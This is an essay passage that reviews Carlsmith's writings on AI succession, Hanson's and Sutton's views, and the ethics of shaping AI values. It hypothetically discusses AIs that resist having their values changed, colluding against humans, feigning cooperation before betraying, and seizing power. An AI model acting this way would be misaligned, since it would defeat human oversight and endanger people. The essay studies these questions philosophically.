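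There is a traditional argument for leaving our descendants room to improve on our values. If we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, perhaps he would come to agree. If so, he would have made a mistake by his own standards if he had prevented later generations from abolishing it. This is a good argument, and Carlsmith agrees that a future worth having needs such room.

Hanson can't rely on it, however, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the changes. He seems to believe that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should still copy their lack of control. Carlsmith points out that this would lead to a future that would horrify us even once we fully understood it, and asks why that would be good. Hanson brought up future humans to make people more relaxed about AIs, but if he is right about how values change, anyone who wants the future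 to be valuable has a reason to seek more control over the values of future humans.

Hanson could instead defend restraint as fairness between generations: we got to form our own values, so we owe our descendants the same chance, whether or not the Greeks would have liked the result. This is a better argument than the appeal to our gladness, but accepting it means accepting a future that may be terrible by our standards. How much that matters depends partly on how far values would drift, and Carlsmith suspects that the Greeks, or hunter-gatherers, would be less horrified on reflection than Hanson thinks.

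### Sally, Bill and the boulder

Hanson sometimes describes attempts to influence the values of future people as brainwashing or lobotomy. Carlsmith replies with an example in which a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, a paperclipper. You divert it to a button that will create Bill, a deontologist, who thinks morality is largely a matter of following certain rules. You haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never had a mind for you to change. To brainwash her, you would have to let her be created and then alter her until she thought like Bill.

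The example shows that influencing which people will exist needn't wrong anyone in the way that brainwashing does, but not that you were entitled to choose. Carlsmith himself asks who you are to divert the boulder, and whether you are playing God. Diverting the boulder is quite like choosing between two AI designs before building either. It is less like today's AI training, which Carlsmith notes doesn't look like creating a mind from scratch and raises much more serious worries about brainwashing.

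Carlsmith is uncomfortable about controlling the values of future humans, even if they would otherwise create a world that is worthless to us. He thinks Hanson is right to notice this discomfort and connect it with AI, and that people working on alignment ought to feel it. Hanson has made it hard to treat a future difference in values as a sufficient reason for controlling AIs without accepting the same reason for controlling our grandchildren, though he hasn't shown that people working on alignment are prejudiced.

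### What Hanson has said since

In more recent interviews, Hanson has come closer to saying what he wants from the future. In *Robin Hanson*, an interview with the podcaster Geoff Nielsen about ten years after *The Age of Em*, he said he didn't place much importance on the future sharing all his cultural values. He mainly wants our descendants to grow in number, ability and wisdom and to spread through space, as long as they are about as content as most humans have been, or find their lives about as meaningful.

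This partly answers Carlsmith's question about how alien is too alien. A universe of paperclips with nobody in it would fail Hanson's condition, and so would one full of efficient machines that felt nothing. Hanson therefore has a reason to care what AIs will value, although he asks much less of them than Yudkowsky does. His disagreement with Carlsmith becomes narrower and more factual, because it depends on whether competition would produce contented beings without anyone aiming for them.

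Hanson also told Nielsen that new forms of life and society come to dominate in the long run. Foragers replaced other primates, farmers replaced foragers, and industrial societies replaced farmers. He said the older forms should join the new world as best they can. A farmer could follow this advice by moving to the city and working in a factory, but a chimpanzee couldn't take up farming, and it isn't obvious which of them we would resemble if AIs came to dominate.

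He has also become worried about human culture. Daniel Faggella, in *Robin Hanson* (2025), summarises an interview in which Hanson warned that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilisations robust. Hanson expects our world order to collapse and a more adaptive one to replace it unless we radically change course. So he doesn't welcome every change in values, because he fears those that leave a civilisation unable to survive. That fear is sensible, but a civilisation can be able to survive without being worth preserving, so Hanson still needs his condition about contented lives to judge which ones are.

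### Sutton's four steps

Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, one of the highest honours in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards by trial and error. In September 2025 he explained his view of succession to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. He thinks that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, for four reasons:

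1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel agreed with all four steps. The last seems the weakest, at least as a certainty, because intelligence isn't the only source of power and an AI might not want more power. Sutton's conclusion also covers humans who use AI to enhance themselves, and he accepts that succession could turn out well or badly. None of the four steps concerns what the successors will want.

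Sutton still encourages people to feel positive about it. He says humans have tried to understand themselves for thousands of years, and building intelligence would be a triumph of that effort. He also asks us to take the point of view of the universe. Stars formed out of dust, planets came from stars, and life arose on planets. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas we are beginning to design intelligent things that can design others. He counts this as one of the universe's four great stages and thinks we should be proud of it. It seems to him that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers.

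Patel objected that kinship isn't enough, since Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over who controls states or atom bombs anyway, and that how you feel about change depends on how good you think things are now. He thinks they are pretty bad. Patel responded that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolshevik Revolution would bring. This is a strong reply, because a bad situation makes change more attractive, but not every change would be an improvement.

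Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but he called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that it must go the way one person wants, and warned against feeling entitled because humans were here first. He would rather people work on their own lives and local goals. Patel compared AIs to children, saying that good parents don't plan their child's career but do try to teach honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton doubted whether there are universal values we can all agree on, but he accepted much of this and added that change should be voluntary. Many people who work on alignment would be happy with an AI that was honest, refused to do harm and imposed nothing on anyone.

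Sutton's technical views, if right, also weaken one of Hanson's reasons for expecting AIs to have human-like values, which is that they will grow up in human roles. Sutton thinks that imitating people is the wrong way to build intelligence, and expects the best future systems to learn from their own experience. He also warns that an AI that absorbed knowledge from another might take in hidden goals that warped it, and that this could destroy it. So he doesn't think a mind should be indifferent to what changes its goals, and people can reasonably care about what changes their civilisation's goals.

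### Does winning make it good?

Accelerationists, who want technology and markets to advance as fast as possible, sometimes seem to trust whatever wins. In the third essay, Carlsmith distinguishes between them. Many just believe that growth is good and that AI isn't very dangerous, or that free markets will lead to lots of conscious flourishing. These are mostly claims about facts. He criticizes a more extreme view, which at its limit means worshipping strength and competition wherever they lead. He associates this view with the philosopher Nick Land, though he doesn't claim to know Land's work deeply.

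Carlsmith objects that strength can lead to prison camps, or to self-replicating grey goo that kills people. Casual supporters of this view, when asked what they would think if the Nazis were the strongest, tend to answer that the Nazis wouldn't be. That is a prediction about who would win, and it leaves open whether a Nazi victory would have been good. Carlsmith thinks strength does favour goodness in some ways, because free and tolerant societies attract talent and waste less on conflict, but this has to be checked case by case. He is also unimpressed by the idea that we should serve a "thermodynamic will of the universe". If we want to side with the eventual winner, he suggests, we should support the vacuum, which physics will bring about without our help.

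Most of this does not apply to Sutton, who predicts that the most intelligent beings will win but also says that the result could be bad. It does apply to his appeal to the universe's point of view. An event can be a major transition in cosmic history without being good, and the arrival of grey goo would be an example. An indifferent universe provides no standard by which designed minds are better than evolved ones, so Sutton's pride in the transition has to come from his own values. Those values may be good, such as a love of understanding, but a future could lack understanding too.

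### Inevitable, good, or wrong to resist

People who discuss succession can easily confuse the claims that it will happen, that it would be good, and that resisting it would be wrong. Sutton argues mainly for the first and encourages people to believe the second. Google co-founder Larry Page went further and contended that restraining the rise of digital minds would be wrong, according to a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

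If AIs are going to succeed us, aligning them matters more, because they will be in charge. Parents likewise have reason to bring their children up well because they expect the children to outlive them. The inevitability of succession would weaken the case for alignment only if we also couldn't influence the AIs' values, and Sutton's four steps don't show that. In the last essay, Carlsmith writes that at least some small part of what the universe becomes is up to us.

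Whether the belief that AI succession would be good weakens the case for alignment depends on what would make succession good. If any superintelligence would create a wonderful future, whatever it wanted, there would be little point in aligning it, except to protect the people alive now. Neither Hanson nor Sutton defends a claim that strong. If succession would be good only when the AIs have decent values, that is a reason to align them. Hanson predicts that AIs will turn out enough like us anyway, which would make special efforts to align them less necessary, but Carlsmith finds this the least well supported part of Hanson's case.

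Someone who thinks it is wrong to resist succession may agree that alignment would make the future better and still object to the means. But even if it is wrong to keep AIs subordinate forever, it could still be right to avoid building one that wants to kill people. Carlsmith points out that our ordinary norms allow strong measures against anyone who tries to kill us, rob us or overthrow the government. They give much less guidance about a group that obeys the law and gradually gains influence over the future. Page's position is therefore hardest to defend when restraint prevents violence, and easier to defend when the only purpose of restraint is to ensure that no later mind wants anything we don't.

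## How Carlsmith combines respect for AIs with the case for alignment

Arguments about whose values should rule the future assume that someone's values will rule it. Near the end of the fifth essay, Carlsmith turns from that question to the balance of power. People have never all had the same values, and they live together partly because laws, elections and rival interests keep any of them from gaining unlimited power. The paperclipper is frightening largely because it becomes dictator of the universe, and he thinks that would be frightening whoever did it.

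The problem is still hard, because AI could upset whatever balance exists. Carlsmith questions the comfort some people take in the idea that there will be many AIs with different values, so that none becomes dictator, because it matters what those values are. A world where staple-maximisers and thumbtack-maximisers trade and fight might be slightly better than one with only paperclips, but all the humans could still be dead. Yudkowsky expects AIs to make deals with each other and leave humans out, since we would have nothing to offer and no way to defend ourselves.

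Carlsmith concludes that agents who care about good things need enough power to protect those things, but don't need to rule. That is much less power than Alexander's Gardener would have, though how much less is unclear, because staying safe from a vastly stronger opponent might take nearly as much power as being in charge.

### Niceness, liberalism and boundaries

If nobody is to rule, agents with different values need norms for how to treat each other. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith looks for these in ordinary human ethics and groups them as niceness, liberalism and boundaries. He admits that this label is hazy, and he mostly uses the three ideas together, though they are distinct.

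Niceness means giving some weight to what others want, simply because they want it. In an interview, Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens who have something like factory farms. Fridman might want to change their society, but the two agreed that he wouldn't kill them all while escaping. A total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, could in theory be less nice. Human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so a utilitarian with enough power would have reason to use their atoms for something else, as would an AI that only wants to make paperclips. Carlsmith doesn't favor serving everyone's preferences equally either, partly because some people are sadists.

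Liberalism, in the philosophical sense, is a way for people to share a society while disagreeing about how to live. A noise music fan, a stamp collector and a Mormon don't need the same goals as long as they cooperate on fair terms and leave each other room to live differently.

Boundaries mark what belongs to whom, such as a body, a home or a country. You need to know what belongs to other people before you can leave it to them. Respecting someone's boundaries is different from caring about that person. A landlord can respect a tenant's boundaries without caring about the tenant, and a mother can care so much about her grown daughter that she violates her privacy by reading her letters.

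Carlsmith tests these ideas by imagining kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and fill their garages with neatly sorted boxes of them. Finding the hobby pointless gives you no right to stop it. But if a neighbour tortures people in his backyard, protecting them can justify crossing his fence, because the victims have boundaries too. Carlsmith notices that when Yudkowsky wants to tempt people into taking over an alien world, he gives the aliens something like factory farms or has them eat their own conscious children, rather than just having them waste resources. Carlsmith thinks that if Fridman woke up among peaceful paperclip-makers who didn't suffer, he should mostly leave them alone.

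Some cases between the hobbyist and the torturer are harder to judge. A reader called tailcalled, commenting on *Being nicer than Clippy*, pointed out that parents override their children's wishes both when they abuse them and when they send them to school or have them vaccinated. We tell these apart by the harm done, and people disagree bitterly about what counts as harm. Carlsmith accepts that his ethic is not neutral and that drawing the lines takes particular human values. The same reader raised another problem, which is worse for AIs than for humans. Someone could make huge numbers of copies of the simplest being whose boundaries count, and if every copy had an equal claim to resources, whoever copied fastest would get the most.

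Suppose the paperclip-lovers are so productive that they legally come to hold more power than everyone else combined. They still respect everyone's rights, and the rest of us live comfortably, but most of the universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith would regard this as a catastrophic waste. Still, he thinks it is closer to losing a race for uninhabited land than to being invaded. You may compete as hard as you like for the land, but you can't use the violence you could use against an invader. If any difference in values justified violence, we could have peace only by giving everyone the same values.

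### A share for AIs

Yudkowsky considered what a team of programmers should do with an extremely powerful AI that reliably did what they wanted. He proposed that it should carry out what all living humans would want if they were wiser and better informed, to the extent that they would agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. He thought it would be unfair for the programmers to use only their own wishes, and that they shouldn't be jerks.

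Carlsmith thinks the same reasons apply to AIs, if by then we share the world with AIs that are moral patients and at least as intelligent as humans. Excluding them for not being human would be prejudice. If we excluded them because their values would make the future worse by our standards, the same reason would also exclude many humans, and in the end everyone but the programmers. He is also unusually open to tolerating AIs that aren't sentient, since aliens with their own theory of consciousness might inspect our minds and decide that we lacked the essential feature.

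Wei Dai made the strongest criticism of this in the comments on the same essay. He argued that humans should keep their options open, since we can always give power away later. If we give it away now, our descendants might study moral philosophy for millions of years, discover what is right, and then find that AIs already own most of the universe. Carlsmith answered that the programmers could make the same argument for keeping power from the rest of humanity. Dai replied that a small group that kept all the power would provoke conflict and might be corrupted, and that only humanity as a whole has a record of steady progress in philosophy. He also distinguished between not taking power away from people and giving AIs power that they don't yet have. This distinction is a good reason to hand over power slowly, but it is much weaker if the AIs already have some power of their own, as they do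 in the situation Carlsmith describes.

### Does it pay to be nice?

Carlsmith thinks there is also a practical case for tolerance. It already gives societies an advantage. For example, many European scientists, including Germans, ended up working on the Manhattan Project rather than for the Nazis. He thinks there may well be crucial stages on the way to advanced AI when humans and AIs have roughly comparable power. AIs that expected a fair share of the future would then have a reason to help bring that future about.

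Steven Byrnes, another reader of the essay, listed reasons why cooperation might stop being worthwhile, though he took no firm position on them. A human who wants allies has to be pleasant or share the gains, but an AI could make more copies of itself, perhaps on chips seized from other AIs. An AI might also act sincerely for years and then betray its friends as soon as it would benefit, which few humans can do. And it might be easier to build tiny robots that ignore boundaries than to build defences against them. Carl Shulman suggested that two AIs unsure of each other's honesty could jointly build a third to enforce their deal, and hand over their resources to it a little at a time. This might keep the peace among AIs, but it would help humans only if we still had something to contribute.

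A commenter on *The technology of liberalism*, another writer's essay that quotes Carlsmith on boundaries, argued that a nicer world depends on spreading out the ability to attack. The commenter said democracy came about because a peasant could easily learn to kill a knight with a gun, and that being productive doesn't protect people, since a slave in a diamond mine can be very productive. If this is right, humans would not be safe merely because AIs found them useful. These objections weaken the practical case once AIs are much stronger than we are, but not the ethical case, because what you owe someone weaker doesn't depend on what they could do to you.

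Carlsmith admits that this isn't enough for a good future, since love, joy and even consciousness could disappear without anyone breaking the law. People who care about these things need enough power to preserve them, and may need to influence what later minds value.

### C. S. Lewis and the poultry-keepers

Lewis thought that such influence could easily become tyranny. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he defended an objective morality, which he called the Tao. He believed that cultures everywhere had recognised it. He imagined a generation with the technology to decide what all later people would value. A few hundred "conditioners" in that generation would in effect rule billions of people not yet born.

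Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but Lewis thought those who believed in the Tao were bound by it themselves. He compared them to grown birds teaching young birds to fly. A Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet to die for one's country may believe it himself. If he instead thinks nothing is objectively right and merely finds the belief useful, he is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. People who deny that moral truths exist and try to give AIs the right values look a lot like Lewis's conditioners.

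In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith takes the resemblance seriously but rejects most of the argument. He argues that even if everyone would be a tyrant without the Tao, that isn't evidence that the Tao exists, and that a tyrant who wrongly believed in it would find it harder to notice his own tyranny. Having the true values also wouldn't excuse every method of spreading them, just as Christianity doesn't excuse inquisitions.

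Carlsmith also thinks Lewis's charge applies to far too much. Small children have no settled values for their parents to consult, so teaching them to share means shaping them to some extent, whether or not the parents believe in moral truths. He compares children to clay, and thinks adults remain partly clay in the hands of their friends, lovers and favourite writers. If all such shaping is tyranny, anyone who denies moral truths and hates tyranny would have to give up most of human life.

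Carlsmith argues that a being can choose freely even if someone else chose its values. Suppose you create Bob, who loves joy, instead of a paperclipper, and you know that Bob will receive a machine that can make either joy or paperclips. You can predict that he will choose joy. Lewis would say that you had enslaved him. Carlsmith disagrees because he is a compatibilist, meaning that he thinks a choice can be free even though it has causes. In his view, Bob acts on his own motives and reasoning, nobody is coercing him, and everyone's motives have outside causes.

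I find this convincing about Bob but not about Bob's maker.

Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime. Each copy would be as free as Bob, but Carlsmith still treats this as tyranny. So it isn't enough for the people you create to be free and glad to exist. Carlsmith also wants the process of choosing to be fair, inclusive and politically legitimate, and he wants civilisation to become far wiser before it makes any choice it can't undo.

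Leaving the matter to nature wouldn't obviously be better, since nature also produced cancer and parasitic wasps. Carlsmith adds that humans are part of nature, so a future we help choose is as natural as one we leave to chance.

### Training minds that already exist

Bob has his values from the start, whereas developers shape AIs through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that it behaves more as they want. Carlsmith thinks it very plausible that, at some point before training ends, the network will have values of its own and won't want anyone to change them. Further training might then resemble brainwashing.

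Carlsmith thinks people who deny that moral truths exist can still tell better ways of influencing others from worse ones. It matters whether the other party consents, understands what is happening and is free to leave, and what method is used. For example, he would be happy for other agents to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by gradient descent on his brain.

Even so, he thinks rewriting a mind is sometimes permissible. In his example, a Nazi is about to kill five children, and you have no bullets, only a dart with a drug that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith says you may fire the dart, and should prefer it to a bullet if you have both. Firing it is justified because the Nazi is about to commit murder. If he were a peaceful paperclip-lover, the difference between his values and yours would not justify it.

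For AIs, this means we may have good reason to change their values so that they respect basic boundaries, especially if there is no other safe and peaceful option. It is much harder to justify turning them into copies of ourselves or ideal servants when those boundaries are already secure and the AIs want to stay as they are. Carlsmith also notes that we would have created any AI that attacked us, which complicates any claim of self-defence. In his Stanford lecture, he said that if AIs become moral patients, there will be at least a strong moral objection to treating them as we do now, and that people need to face the trade-offs they are making.

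### Respect and attunement

Most of this concerns what we may do to a being whose interests count. In *On green*, the eighth essay, Carlsmith looks for a kind of respect that goes further. In his version of the colours from *Magic: The Gathering*, white stands for morality, blue for knowledge, black for power and red for passion. He thinks common explanations of green in terms of these other colours leave something out. They treat green as a reminder that we know too little to meddle, might break moral rules or are too weak to succeed.

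Carlsmith gives the example of an ancient redwood. Cutting one down casually for lumber seems wrong to him, but he can't find a standard reason that fits. He isn't thinking about medicines the forest might contain or other people's enjoyment, and he doesn't claim that the tree is conscious. He admits that the feeling may be confused and that the tree's size may have a lot to do with it.

He also imagines meeting an emissary from an alien civilisation, billions of years old and far wiser than we are. Carlsmith thinks you should ask how dangerous it is, what it wants and what you owe it, but also try to understand it on its own terms, wonder what it makes of you, and be ready to learn. He compares this to being a child among adults who may be dangerous, where the child needs to be respectful without giving up their own judgement. This respect isn't meant to depend on shared values or competence.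 The redwood is a better test of that, because the emissary is so knowledgeable that ordinary admiration could explain much of our response to it.

A commenter on *On green* objected that only people who aren't starving, freezing or running from a tiger can idealise nature. Carlsmith partly agrees, since he thinks green often makes people too modest in their hopes and too fond of things as they are.

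The ninth essay is about attunement, which Carlsmith describes as "a kind of meaning-laden receptivity to the world". His example is the novelist Zadie Smith, who hated Joni Mitchell's music for much of her life until, after a visit to the ruins of Tintern Abbey, it began to make her cry uncontrollably. Her response to the music had changed more than her knowledge of it. Carlsmith thinks ethics needs something like this receptivity. If there are no moral truths, knowledge alone can't supply your values. You also can't just follow your strongest desire, because hunger and fear are often more intense than the experiences he trusts most.

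Attunement may well reveal what a person cares about most deeply. It is weaker evidence about anything else, since someone who is badly wrong can also feel that they have seen something important. Carlsmith says that attunement without knowledge isn't real attunement. This requirement helps with factual mistakes, but it helps less when two well-informed people come away from such experiences with different values.

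### Humanism, and love without trust

Having praised humility at length, Carlsmith uses the last essay to avoid overcorrecting. He argues that some things are simply bad and that it can be right to fight them. His example in the lecture was smallpox, a natural disease that people eradicated. Someone who thought everything natural was sacred would struggle to explain why eradicating it was good. Carlsmith calls his alternative humanism, by which he means working together to make an indifferent universe gentler. Despite the name, he thinks non-humans could be humanists too, even "misaligned" ones.

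Carlsmith also separates love from trust. You can care about a bear and still carry bear spray, and you can love your five-year-old son without letting him manage your money. Carlsmith borrows a distinction from the psychologist Erich Fromm between a fatherly love that depends on merit and a motherly love that survives the child's faults. Both parents could make the same predictions about what the child would do with the money, so motherly love doesn't require illusions like the ones Treadwell had about the bears.

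### Can control be respectful?

The distinction between love and trust supports some restrictions on AIs, since people can keep an AI away from weapons and monitor it without despising it. But parents restrict a child largely for the child's own good, and only until the child grows up, whereas people would restrict AIs mainly to protect themselves, perhaps permanently. Alignment also changes what an AI wants, while bear spray and a locked bank account leave the other party's desires unchanged.

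Carlsmith has to rely on the dart for that. The principle behind it is sensible, because it takes AIs' interests seriously and still lets us protect ourselves. It also rules out a lot that developers might find convenient. But the Nazi is about to shoot, while developers train AIs that have not attacked anyone, in case they do so later. We rarely allow people to do anything so drastic to a human because of what that human might do. The comparison with clay may help, because an AI may have no settled values to violate early in training. But Carlsmith offers no way to tell when an AI has acquired settled values.

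Asking the AI doesn't solve the problem either. A trained AI may say that it is glad to have its values, but training could have produced that gladness too, and the dictator's loyal copies would say the same. Carlsmith rejected this kind of evidence when Hanson asked whether we are glad that the Greeks left our values alone.

We could avoid the problem by not creating such AIs. In 2008, Yudkowsky advised roughly this, at least until we are much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees with the advice but worries that "we're going to need a better plan", and he doesn't try to offer one in the essay.

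Carlsmith has since faced the question in practice, through his work on Claude's constitution. He also later suggested that AIs with alien motivations might still behave safely. If so, developers could leave much of an AI's character alone and focus on whether it will harm people or seize power. But he wouldn't rely on such motivations to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power, so his self-defence principle could permit quite deep changes to an AI that would rather stay as it is. The essays give no method for weighing the AI's objection against our safety.
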